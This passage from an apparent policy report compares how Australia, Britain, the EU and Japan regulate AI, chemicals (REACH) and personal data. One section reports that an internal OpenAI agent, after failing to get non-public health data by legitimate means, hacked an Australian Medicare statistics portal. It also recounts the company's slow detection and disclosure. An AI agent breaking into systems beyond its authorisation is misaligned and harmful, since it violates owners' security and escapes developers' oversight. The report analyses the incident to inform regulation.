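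By July 2026 the Australian government was again planning binding rules, but mostly for data centres. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised in *AI in Australia's interests* that the standards would become law early in 2027. These territorial rules would require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The announcement also promised that artists would control whether companies trained AI on their work. Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, interpreted the prime minister's accompanying speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would carry conditions. When Albanese gave that speech, his government did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website.

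### The Medicare portal breach

The clearest account of the breach comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

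OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for the public to report security problems. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

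OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

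The delay had separate causes. About 54 days passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it, and another 29 passed before it sent the email. A law requiring prompt notice after discovery could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. Shortening that first period would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better. The nine days after the email were mainly the Australian government's responsibility.

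The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, though it described the company as constructive afterwards. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking and were not designed to spot a new kind of incident like this one.

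### Which foreign rule would have required notice?

Safety work on a model can benefit people in every country that uses it, but reports, inspection rights and penalties belong to the authority whose law creates them. The Medicare breach is a good test of this distinction. The table counts each deadline from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Would the breach have qualified? | Latest deadline | Who would have received the report |
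|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear | 17 August, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027, and probably not even then | 15 August | New York state |

The EU's rules come closest to applying, but they may not cover internal agents, and OpenAI could argue that reading some program files was not a serious breach. In California, as with the Hugging Face break-in, the breach would probably have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI.

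None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach, even if it had met every definition. Australia also had no AI regulator that the Commission could have agreed to share confidential reports with.

California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger might help a foreign government in an emergency, because the law does not say that the authority a developer notifies must be American. The Medicare breach put nobody in such danger, so the rule would not have applied.

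Australian law had the same gap. The Cyber Security Act's 72-hour reporting duty covers businesses that pay a ransom after a cyber attack (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*). The critical infrastructure law places its reporting duties on owners and operators (Chambers and Partners, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). These duties depend on the victim knowing about the attack, but in this case only the company whose agent had carried it out knew.

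The breach also weakens the idea that Australia can at least count on foreign rules for safer products. Rules on the models Australians buy would not have protected the portal, because OpenAI was not selling this agent to anyone and had not given it the safeguards that come with its public models.

### What Australia now proposes

By late September ministers were considering making breach reporting compulsory in the laws planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November they went further and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail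 to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

The government also accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Several Australian experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, but existing computer offences generally apply only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

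Reporting would probably be the easiest of these duties to impose on a foreign company. OpenAI already has staff who prepare incident reports for the EU, so sending one to Canberra would be a small burden compared with leaving the Australian market. Compulsory model checks would be a bigger burden, especially if they delayed a release. Australia's economy is about half the size of Britain's, so the British business secretary's fear of losing access to frontier models should apply even more strongly there. Australian ministers have nevertheless chosen to legislate, after an incident showed them how little they would learn without a law.

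Alongside legal measures, the rapid review recommends exchanging staff with frontier developers and encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. Governments usually defend lighter rules as a way to attract investment, whereas the review recommends it partly as a way to gain control. An office or data centre in Australia would put some of a company's operations within the new regulator's reach, but the company could also threaten to withdraw the jobs and spending it had brought.

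## Chemicals: Britain's separate register beside the EU's

When Britain left the EU's single market in January 2021, it kept the EU's chemicals law almost unchanged but lost access to the safety data that companies had filed under it. British ministers could set lighter rules than the EU's, but they have spent most of the time since trying to make their own system affordable. In December 2025 they chose to follow EU decisions by default.

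### How REACH controls a market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), dates from 2007. Under its central principle, "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The company must describe how people use the substance and supply data on its hazards, such as whether it irritates skin or kills fish. Larger tonnages require more data. Companies that register the same substance share the studies, usually through a consortium that sells access to companies that register later.

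A company can start selling a chemical once it has registered it, but registration doesn't mean regulators have approved it. They use the registration data to decide later whether to step in. For example, they can impose a restriction, which bans a substance or limits its use. Restrictions on sale cover both domestic production and imports, as the European Commission explains, and can apply to substances that nobody has to register.

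A factory in Ohio has no duties of its own under REACH. Its EU importers must register the chemicals they buy from it, or the factory can appoint a representative in the EU to register them instead. Either way, the regulator can penalise someone in the EU. The AI Act applies the same idea by requiring foreign developers to appoint an EU representative.

Authorisation is partly a territorial rule. Companies need permission to use substances on the authorisation list within the EU, but finished goods made with them elsewhere can be imported without it. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by moving its factory to Turkey and shipping the goods back. ECHA can close this gap by proposing a restriction on the goods themselves, which turns the duty into a market-access rule and removes the reason to move.

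### Paying twice for the same data

Britain's version, UK REACH, covers England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland still applies EU REACH so that its companies can sell freely in both Britain and the EU.

About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the environment department. ECHA did not pass the registration data to the new British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Britain initially recognised the EU registrations that British companies held, but those companies had to submit full data later. So did companies that had bought chemicals from EU suppliers and had never needed a registration before.

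Defra put the one-off cost at about £2 billion, within a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion. Most of this spending would have produced no new knowledge, because British companies would have paid European consortia for access to existing studies or repeated the tests. Defra's *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024) breaks the estimate down into an average of £103,000 for each of 21,000 substances, or nearly £2.2 billion. Defra warns there that companies facing such costs might drop substances from the British market or raise prices.

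Ministers responded by postponing the deadlines, which depend on a substance's tonnage and hazards.

| Year of decision | Deadlines for full registration |
|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

The latest postponement became law in July 2026. HSE has to check a fifth of the registrations, and its deadline for the last group is now October 2036. Environmental groups objected that a regulator without the data cannot tell whether companies understand the risks of the chemicals they sell.

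### A lighter register that depends on the EU's

In March 2026 the government published its permanent model, under which a company would tell HSE its conclusions about a substance's hazards without supplying all the studies behind them. The company would still describe how people use the substance and come into contact with it. HSE could ask for more data later through a "transitional evaluation", though Defra assumed in its 2024 costing that HSE would do this for only about 21 substances a year.

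Defra had planned to balance the lighter requirements for hazard data with stricter ones for information on use and exposure, but dropped the stricter ones after companies complained about the effort. A consultation on the legal text closed on 10 November (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*), so the new model is still a proposal.

The 2024 costing put the average saving at £75,000 a substance, leaving £28,000 to pay, or about £590 million across 21,000 substances. Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill* reports a similar figure in a complaint from the Alliance of Chemical Associations, a group of trade bodies. The two sides roughly agree on the lighter model's cost but disagree about whether British companies should have to pay it at all.

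Defra argues that the model is safe because HSE would normally reach the same conclusions as the EU from the same studies. About three-quarters of respondents to its consultation agreed that removing the detailed hazard data would not compromise protection. But most of them were businesses that stood to save money, and 55 per cent of the campaign groups disagreed.

Defra's argument works only while Britain wants to reach the EU's conclusions. If HSE decided that a solvent was safer than ECHA believed, it would need evidence to defend that decision, and under the new model it would usually have to request that evidence first. Keeping the register cheap in this way therefore makes it harder for Britain to diverge. Green Alliance's *What has happened to British chemicals regulation since Brexit* (2025), a report from an environmental think tank, makes the similar point that the proposed data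 model relies on Britain and the EU sharing the same hazard conclusions.

### Thirteen restrictions to one

Britain fell behind on restrictions mostly because its regulator was slow. According to a count by the campaign group CHEM Trust, cited in a December 2025 Green Alliance report, the EU had adopted 13 restrictions since the split and Britain one. The EU had also added 42 substances to its list of substances of very high concern, while Britain had added none.

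The only British restriction covers lead in ammunition, which kills thousands of birds a year. Reaching a decision took four and a half years and more than £1 million of public money. The restriction became law on 1 April 2026, but its ban on lead shot at outdoor ranges does not apply until April 2029, according to *UK REACH restriction on lead in ammunition* (2026).

EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) uses a different starting point, reporting 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages as of 23 July 2026. Such counts are a poor measure of how much safer Europeans are, since a ban on microplastics in thousands of products matters far more than one on tar-like chemicals in clay pigeons. But the gap between EU and British restrictions is too wide to dismiss. It may soon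 grow, because an ECHA committee finished assessing a broad ban on PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, on 19 November.

HSE has had trouble recruiting experts, and it has one scientific advisory board, while the EU has separate committees and many national authorities. Green Alliance calls the result "passive divergence". The EU kept adding rules and Britain did not keep up, without any minister having to decide that British consumers should have weaker protection from a particular chemical.

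### Choosing to follow the EU

The government changed course on 1 December 2025, promising in its environmental plan to reform UK REACH by December 2028 so that Britain could adopt protections faster and more in line with its closest trading partners, "especially the EU". In its March 2026 response, Defra made alignment with EU decisions the default, unless there were "compelling reasons to diverge". It also conceded that Britain's slower pace had harmed its chemicals industry, which has close ties to the EU's.

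Officials told a trade show in 2026 that only "very exceptional circumstances" would justify a British rule that differs from the EU's. *UK to prioritise alignment with EU on chemicals regulation* (Baker, 2026) reports that these are understood to include national security. In June the environment minister Emma Hardy told MPs that the government was still defining the exceptions and would consult on them (Hansard, *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

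Britain has also moved toward the EU's rules on hazard labels. HSE had decided not to adopt the EU's new hazard classes, which include chemicals that disrupt hormones, unless the rest of the world did. But the new labels were going to apply in Northern Ireland, and unionist politicians there tried to block them. The government rejected the attempt in January 2025 and promised to consult on a single system for the whole UK. By October 2026 HSE intended to adopt six new EU hazard classes after a public consultation, according to UK Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026).

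Britain can still decide whether and when to copy each EU rule, but it has no vote on what the rule says. The Chemical Industries Association says that copying EU decisions does not remove trade barriers while companies must register twice. The association wants Britain and the EU to use the cooperation on chemicals already provided for in their trade agreement, which allows them to consult each other on scientific data only if both agree.

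### A waterproofing chemical in both systems

In September 2024 the European Commission adopted a restriction on PFHxA, a PFAS chemical, and its close relatives, which manufacturers use to repel water and grease. It bans their sale and use in rain jackets and other consumer textiles, food packaging, waterproofing sprays, cosmetics and some firefighting foam. It does not cover other uses, including semiconductors and batteries. Britain has not adopted an equivalent restriction.

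Suppose two British companies each make a PFHxA-related chemical for waterproofing jackets. The domestic company sells only in Britain and owns no test data. The exporter also sells in the EU and owns the studies it used for its EU registration. The table uses Defra's average costs, though actual costs vary a lot with tonnage.

| | Domestic company | Exporter |
|---|---|---|
| British registration under the original rules | About £103,000 | At most about £28,000 |
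| British registration under the lighter model | About £28,000 | At most about £28,000 |
| EU registration | None | Already paid for, plus an EU representative |
| Sales for British rain jackets | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sales for EU rain jackets | None to lose | Banned |

The lighter model saves the domestic company about £75,000 and the exporter almost nothing. Companies that already owned their data told Defra much the same. The exporter has to find a replacement chemical for its EU customers anyway, and will sell it in Britain too if that is cheaper than making both chemicals. This is the same comparison of L and D as in the cost model for AI.

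British shoppers might therefore find jackets with and without PFHxA on the same rail. The domestic company may not be able to use the chemical for long, because the government plans to bring British rules closer to the EU's by 2028. A company deciding whether to build a new production line would be unwise to rely on the rules staying different.

Being outside the EU can also make compliance more expensive. Andrew Cooper, a Labour MP, told the same June committee about Indaver, which recycles chemicals in Cheshire. To sell a recovered chemical in the EU, Indaver must register it there again, even though the chemical's structure has not changed. A recycler in Belgium can rely on the original registration. Indaver would avoid that cost by moving to the EU, where the rules are stricter.

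### A British mark that few companies need

Britain took a simpler approach to ordinary product safety. The CE mark on a toy or machine is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. For riskier products, an independent body must test the design first. In January 2021 Britain introduced its own mark, UKCA, and planned to make it compulsory for most goods that had carried the CE mark.

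Manufacturers objected to paying for a second round of tests and labels on identical products. The government postponed the deadline several times. In 2023 it announced that it would accept CE marks indefinitely for most products, and it put this into law in 2024. The EU does not accept the UKCA mark in return.

A company that sells toasters in both Leeds and Lyon can use the CE mark in both. A company that sells only in Leeds can use either the CE mark or the British UKCA mark, but UKCA saves it money only if the British tests are cheaper. The saving is usually small because the two sets of rules are still similar for most products.

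British testing bodies lost more under the arrangement, because they can no longer certify goods for the EU. A manufacturer that needs an outside test will usually pay a European body whose certificate works in both markets. According to Steptoe's *UK product safety rules*, businesses on both sides have called for more cooperation, and many want each side to recognise the other's tests.

The chemicals industry wants the British government to go as far as it did with the CE mark. *Alignment on REACH bans, authorisations and restrictions alone won't save UK-EU chemicals trade*, a statement from the Alliance of Chemical Associations, argues for full recognition of EU registrations. Defra had already rejected a related proposal to exempt existing substances permanently from full registration. It said the exemption would move responsibility for safety from companies to the regulator, and could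 leave businesses importing from the EU selling chemicals they had never identified.

### Do strict rules drive factories abroad?

Economists have long tested the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental rules push production into countries with weaker ones. The best studies find a real but usually modest effect.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, by Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008), compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. For the average industry, the regulatory costs explained an increase in net imports equal to about 10 per cent of the total growth in trade. The paper also showed why simpler studies had missed the effect. If an industry's dirtiest factories move to Mexico, the remaining ones are cleaner and spend less on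 pollution control, so the industry seems to have faced mild rules all along.

Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act regulated polluting factories much more strictly in counties with dirty air, so she could compare companies that were more and less exposed to it. The law led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Both percentages are relative to what the companies already had abroad, not to their American production. The heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, where rules were generally weakest.

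Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reached a similar view of the wider literature in their 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. They found that environmental regulation harmed trade, jobs and investment in the short term, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the harm was small compared with other trends in production.

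Most pollution haven studies are about territorial rules on factories, such as the Clean Air Act, rather than market-access rules, such as a REACH restriction on rain jackets. They are therefore useful for predicting what a licence for AI training runs might do, but much less useful for judging the AI Act.

A 2015 survey for the Commission, which Defra cites, comes closer to measuring the effect of a market-access rule. Between 69 and 78 per cent of chemical companies said they had absorbed the cost of EU registration, 19 to 22 per cent had raised prices, and 13 per cent had altered production. Altering production could mean anything from dropping a product to moving a plant, so probably fewer than 13 per cent moved.

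Britain's experience is a poor test of whether lighter rules attract industry, because its restrictions were lighter than the EU's but its second register made the whole system more expensive for many companies. Business Quarter's *Science advisers call for UK chemicals roadmap* (2026) lists the pressures that government advisers see on the industry: energy costs, ageing infrastructure, weak investment and regulatory uncertainty, which five years of moving deadlines probably made worse.

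### What carries over to AI

Like chemical exporters, frontier AI developers have reason to follow EU rules because they don't want to lose such a large market. Chemical regulation also shows how a government can end up with weaker protection without deciding to. If the AI Office adds new duties for frontier models every year, Britain will fall further behind unless its government has the staff and legal power to respond.

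The £2 billion estimate, though, is a bad guide to what a second AI regime would cost. British chemical companies faced that bill because other companies owned the studies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own safety tests and own the results, so they are in the exporter's position. Sending Britain a copy of an EU model report would cost them very little, though it would increase the risk of a leak. The cost would rise if Britain required different tests, or required companies to repeat the same tests before release.

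Company size matters too. According to figures quoted in the June committee, 98 per cent of the 3,195 registered chemical businesses are medium-sized or smaller. Many would find £103,000 a substance a serious expense, but it would be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power.

A government that relies on EU law can see less of the evidence behind EU decisions on AI than behind those on chemicals. ECHA publishes much of its hazard information, so HSE can read it without needing permission and companies in Britain can base their own assessments on it. The AI Office's model reports are confidential, so Britain could copy an EU decision on AI without ever seeing the evidence for it.

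Chemicals also change much less than models do. PFHxA has the same structure as it had ten years ago, so an old toxicity study can still be useful. It is therefore tolerable, though hardly ideal, for Britain to copy a restriction three years late. But a developer may replace a frontier model within months, and can give an existing one new tools or further training after release. Customers may have moved to another model before a slow regulator copies a decision about the old one.

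National borders also contain chemicals better than they contain AI. A customs officer can stop a container of banned jackets at Dover, and a product sold only in Britain mostly stays there, although persistent chemicals spread through air and water. An AI agent can do damage in a country where nobody has sold it, as the Medicare breach showed.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer in the world within hours, or switch the model off. Chemical makers have no comparable way to withdraw PFHxA that has already reached a river. Open-weight models are more like the chemical, because the developer can't correct or switch off copies that others have downloaded.

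## Data protection: lighter national rules under EU conditions

Britain has diverged from the EU more easily on personal data than on chemicals. It has loosened the data protection law it inherited, and companies in the EU can still send personal data to Britain almost as easily as to another EU country. But the EU can end that arrangement if British protection falls too far. Japan has a similar arrangement, but it applies stricter rules to data from the EU than to data collected at home.

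### How the GDPR reaches foreign companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data organisations hold about them, and requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, to use it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

Under the GDPR's territorial rule, a company with an office or subsidiary in the EU must follow the law for data it handles in connection with that establishment, even if the data is about people in Brazil. Under its market-access rule, a company with no presence in the EU must follow the law if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Both rules apply to companies of any size, and the economist Diego Jiménez Hernández puts the number of affected firms at more than 20 million.

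Separate rules cover personal data that leaves the EU. A German hospital that wants to send patient records to a laboratory in India would usually need a contract containing clauses approved by the European Commission, and would have to check whether Indian law lets the laboratory comply with them. The hospital could skip both steps if the laboratory were in a country with an adequacy decision, which is a Commission finding that the country protects personal data well enough.

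Adequacy makes data transfers cheaper and simpler, which matters most to companies that handle data for European clients or share it within a corporate group. It does not exempt anyone from the GDPR. A Japanese shop that sells to Germans must still follow the GDPR for those customers, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019* (2019) makes clear.

### How a country wins and loses adequacy

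A country's protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a country can use different methods from the EU's if they work in practice. The Commission examines the rules for companies, the limits on access by police and intelligence agencies, and whether anyone enforces them. It drafts a decision and asks for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft.

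The GDPR requires the Commission to review each adequacy decision at least every four years. If a country no longer offers adequate protection, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal the decision.

So far the Court of Justice has been a bigger threat to adequacy decisions than the Commission's reviews. It struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It did so mainly because American intelligence agencies could access the data. The United States had widened its surveillance powers after the Commission approved Safe Harbour in 2000. With Privacy Shield, the Court disagreed with the Commission's finding that American protection was good enough.

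Companies bear much of the cost when this happens. After the 2020 ruling, many relied on standard contracts instead, but a contract cannot stop an intelligence agency from demanding data. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States under such contracts.

The Commission approved a third American arrangement that July. American companies can join it by promising to follow a set of privacy principles, and US authorities can penalise those that break the promise. The United States has therefore obtained adequacy for those companies without having a general federal privacy law.

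### What Britain loosened

British ministers once wanted to diverge much further from EU rules. A Conservative bill would have relaxed record-keeping requirements, abolished the post of data protection officer and ended foreign companies' duty to appoint a representative in Britain. It lapsed when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept those requirements and made smaller changes. The EDPB's *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) examined many of these changes.

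| Subject | EU rule | British rule under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Using data without consent for a "legitimate interest" | The organisation must weigh its interest against the person's rights | No such weighing for listed purposes, such as preventing crime |
| Requests to see one's data | No general limit on the effort of searching, though an organisation can refuse excessive requests | A "reasonable and proportionate" search is enough |
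| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Allowed only with consent, for a contract or under a specific law | Allowed more widely if they do not use sensitive data, with a right to human review |
| Approving another country for data transfers | Protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's | Protection must be "not materially lower" than Britain's |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. For example, if a former employee asks a British company for every email that mentions her, the company only has to make a reasonable search, but the courts had developed that limit before Parliament wrote it into law.

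The new list of legitimate interests is more controversial. It lets a shop volunteer customer data to a public body that says it needs the data for its work. The shop can take the body's word for this, but must consider whether it is sending more than the request requires. The EDPB warned that police and intelligence agencies should not use such requests to get round the limits on their compulsory powers. *Draft UK Adequacy Decision*, a briefing from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, argued that the Commission had overestimated the safeguards. Britain's data regulator says in its guidance that any use of the data must still be necessary and proportionate, so the protection depends largely on whether the regulator enforces this.

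Britain kept most of the inherited system, including the main individual rights, a data regulator and large fines. It also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which the EDPB called an important consideration. A future government that left the convention would put the data decision at risk, even if it did not change data protection law.

### The terms of Britain's renewal

The EU's original adequacy decisions for Britain, one for general data transfers and one for law enforcement, date from 2021 and would have expired in June 2025. The Commission extended them by six months so that the UK Parliament could finish its reforms first. On 19 December it renewed them until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years and the option of another renewal, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

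The end date on Britain's adequacy decisions gives the EU extra leverage, because they lapse unless the Commission extends them. Japan's decision has no end date, so the Commission would have to act to end it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) welcomed Britain's continuing alignment but asked the Commission to monitor many points. British ministers can now change some rules on foreign transfers, automated decisions and the regulator's governance through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament. They can also approve transfers to a single foreign company in a country whose general law is too weak. The board asked how ministers would judge whether people could get redress from such a company. If they judged badly, data from France could pass through Britain to a country with poor protection.

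The board was also worried about secret orders that make companies remove encryption when the government asks. Britain's surveillance practices could therefore endanger its adequacy status, although ordinary companies have no control over them.

An invented example shows why a government might settle for small changes. Suppose a looser law saves a million domestic businesses £50 a year each, or £50 million in total, but losing adequacy would cost 40,000 businesses £25,000 a year each, or £1 billion. The looser law is worth it only if it raises the chance of losing adequacy by less than 5 percentage points (£50 million divided by £1 billion). Companies with many European clients would bear the risk, even though most of the savings would go to other companies.

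### Japan's two sets of rules

Japan obtained its adequacy decision in January 2019 and approved data transfers to the EU at the same time. Its data protection law was looser than the GDPR in several ways. Japan's regulator wrote Supplementary Rules for data that companies in the EU send to Japan under the decision, rather than changing the law for everyone.

Consider a Japanese hotel group that takes bookings in Osaka and also receives guest records from a travel agency in Lyon. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019) includes the original Supplementary Rules, which would have required the group to treat the two sets of records differently:

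- Information about sexual orientation or trade union membership counted as sensitive in the Lyon records, but Japanese law did not put it in that category for the Osaka records.
- A guest from Lyon could ask to see data that the hotel planned to delete within six months. An Osaka guest had no such right.
- The hotel had to record why the agency had sent the Lyon data and keep to that purpose. Another Japanese company that received the data from the hotel had to do the same.
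- Before sending the Lyon data to a call centre in a third country, the hotel usually needed the guest's informed consent or a contract that guaranteed equivalent protection. It could not rely on an Asia-Pacific certification scheme that Japanese law accepted for other data.

To follow these rules, a company has to keep track of which records came from the EU for as long as it holds them. The European Commission suggested tagging each record or keeping EU data in a separate database. In the earlier cost model for AI, this tracking is part of D, the cost of keeping two versions. The hotel could avoid the tracking by applying the stricter rules to everybody, at a cost of L.

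As a third option, a Japanese company that already received European data under standard contracts could keep using those contracts without taking any new measures to comply with the Supplementary Rules, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2018). If a guest in Lyon books directly on a website the hotel aims at French customers, the GDPR still applies to that booking.

### How the two sets of rules have changed

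The gap between Japan's general rules and its rules for EU data has narrowed in some places. Japan's 2020 reform, in force since April 2022, gave everyone rights over data that companies plan to delete quickly, so the regulator scrapped the separate EU rule. The reform also required companies to tell everyone more about the risks before asking for consent to send their data abroad. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) says the adequacy decision contributed to this convergence. The Commission has an interest in saying so, and Japan reviews its law every three years anyway, but Japan did turn rules it had written for Europeans into general law.

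The same reform also opened a new gap by relaxing the rules for pseudonymised data. A company has removed names and other identifying details from such data but may still be able to link it back to individuals. After talks with the Commission, Japan added a Supplementary Rule in 2023 that lets companies use pseudonymised data from the EU only for statistics, not for decisions about a particular person. The two sides closed the gap without any formal threat to the adequacy decision.

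Enforcement has been much weaker. The European Commission's *first review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) found that the Japanese regulator had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations. Companies may have complied fully, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence of this because people in Europe can hardly tell how a Japanese company organises its databases. The webpage for the regulator's enquiry line also listed help as available in "Japanese only", though staff could in principle help in English. The Commission urged Japan to carry out random checks, but it still confirmed the decision and proposed reviewing it every four years instead of every two.

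Japan has since loosened its law again. Amendments promulgated in July 2026 will let companies share personal data without consent for statistical work, including AI training, if the risk to individuals is low. Companies will also face surcharges for some violations. Both changes must take effect by July 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The Commission may want another Supplementary Rule, because training a commercial AI model goes well beyond what is usually meant by statistics.

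### Did the GDPR drive investment away?

The best-known evidence that the GDPR hurt investment comes from Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). They used two commercial databases to track investments in young technology companies from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared the change in the EU after the law took effect with the change in the United States over the same period, so that worldwide booms and slumps would largely cancel out.

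A study found 26.1 per cent fewer monthly investment deals in the EU relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), an announcement from INFORMS, the association that published the study. The drop was about 31 per cent for companies that depended heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals. The pattern fits the explanation that GDPR reduced investment fairly well. Deals for consumer businesses, which handle more personal data, began falling when the EU adopted the law in 2016, while deals for companies that sell to other businesses fell only after enforcement began in 2018.

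A relative fall can be misleading, though. If the EU stayed at 100 deals a month while the American total rose from 100 to 135, this method would show a 26 per cent shortfall in the EU. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Diverted investment also distorts the figure. If the EU and the United States both started with 100 deals and ten moved from the EU to the United States, the EU would lose 10 per cent of its deals but end up 18 per cent behind (90 against 110).

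Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable control group among the field's main difficulties. Many American companies also have to follow the GDPR, so the United States cannot serve as a comparison group unaffected by the law. Most of the studies Johnson reviewed reported harm to companies, but Johnson also found evidence of real improvements in privacy. The venture study also ends less than a year after enforcement began, and the effect was largest in the first six months.

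A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated investors by location. It found that American investors led 20.63 per cent fewer monthly deals in the EU relative to deals in American companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 per cent, but that result was not statistically significant. Joint deals between American and EU investors became about 37 per cent more likely, mainly because Americans joined deals led by European investors. They seem to have wanted a partner who understood the local rules.

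This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring relocation, but it measures where investors put their money and does not show that any start-up moved. Jia and colleagues raise the possibility that promising EU companies will eventually leave in search of better financing.

### Fewer apps and less data

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. Both figures measure a decline in activity, not a move to other countries.

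*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It finds that the timing of the fall does not closely match that of the law, and that app downloads rose by about 16 per cent between late 2017 and late 2018. The rise in downloads is a weak objection, because thousands of obscure apps could vanish without people downloading less. A stronger objection is that Europe provided less than 18 per cent of the store's revenue, so a developer who disliked the GDPR could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept selling it elsewhere, unless the app earned too little to justify the effort. Google also removed apps from the store itself, which could explain some of the disappearances, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones.

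*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has better data on what companies did internally. It uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU companies stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less data processing than the American ones.

This too mainly measures a reduction in activity. The study compares companies, rather than data centres in Europe and America. A company that moved its data to another provider might look the same as one that deleted it, and encouraging deletion was one aim of the GDPR.

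Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which implies that data made up roughly 0.5 to 3 per cent of costs. If data made up 30 per cent of an AI company's costs, the same rise would increase its total costs by 6.6 per cent, so the low average is a poor guide to the effect on companies that rely heavily on data.

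Together, these studies give some support to the claim that EU rules discourage investment and new products, but very little to the claim that they make companies leave. This is what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic for a market-access rule.

### Worldwide rights or European rights

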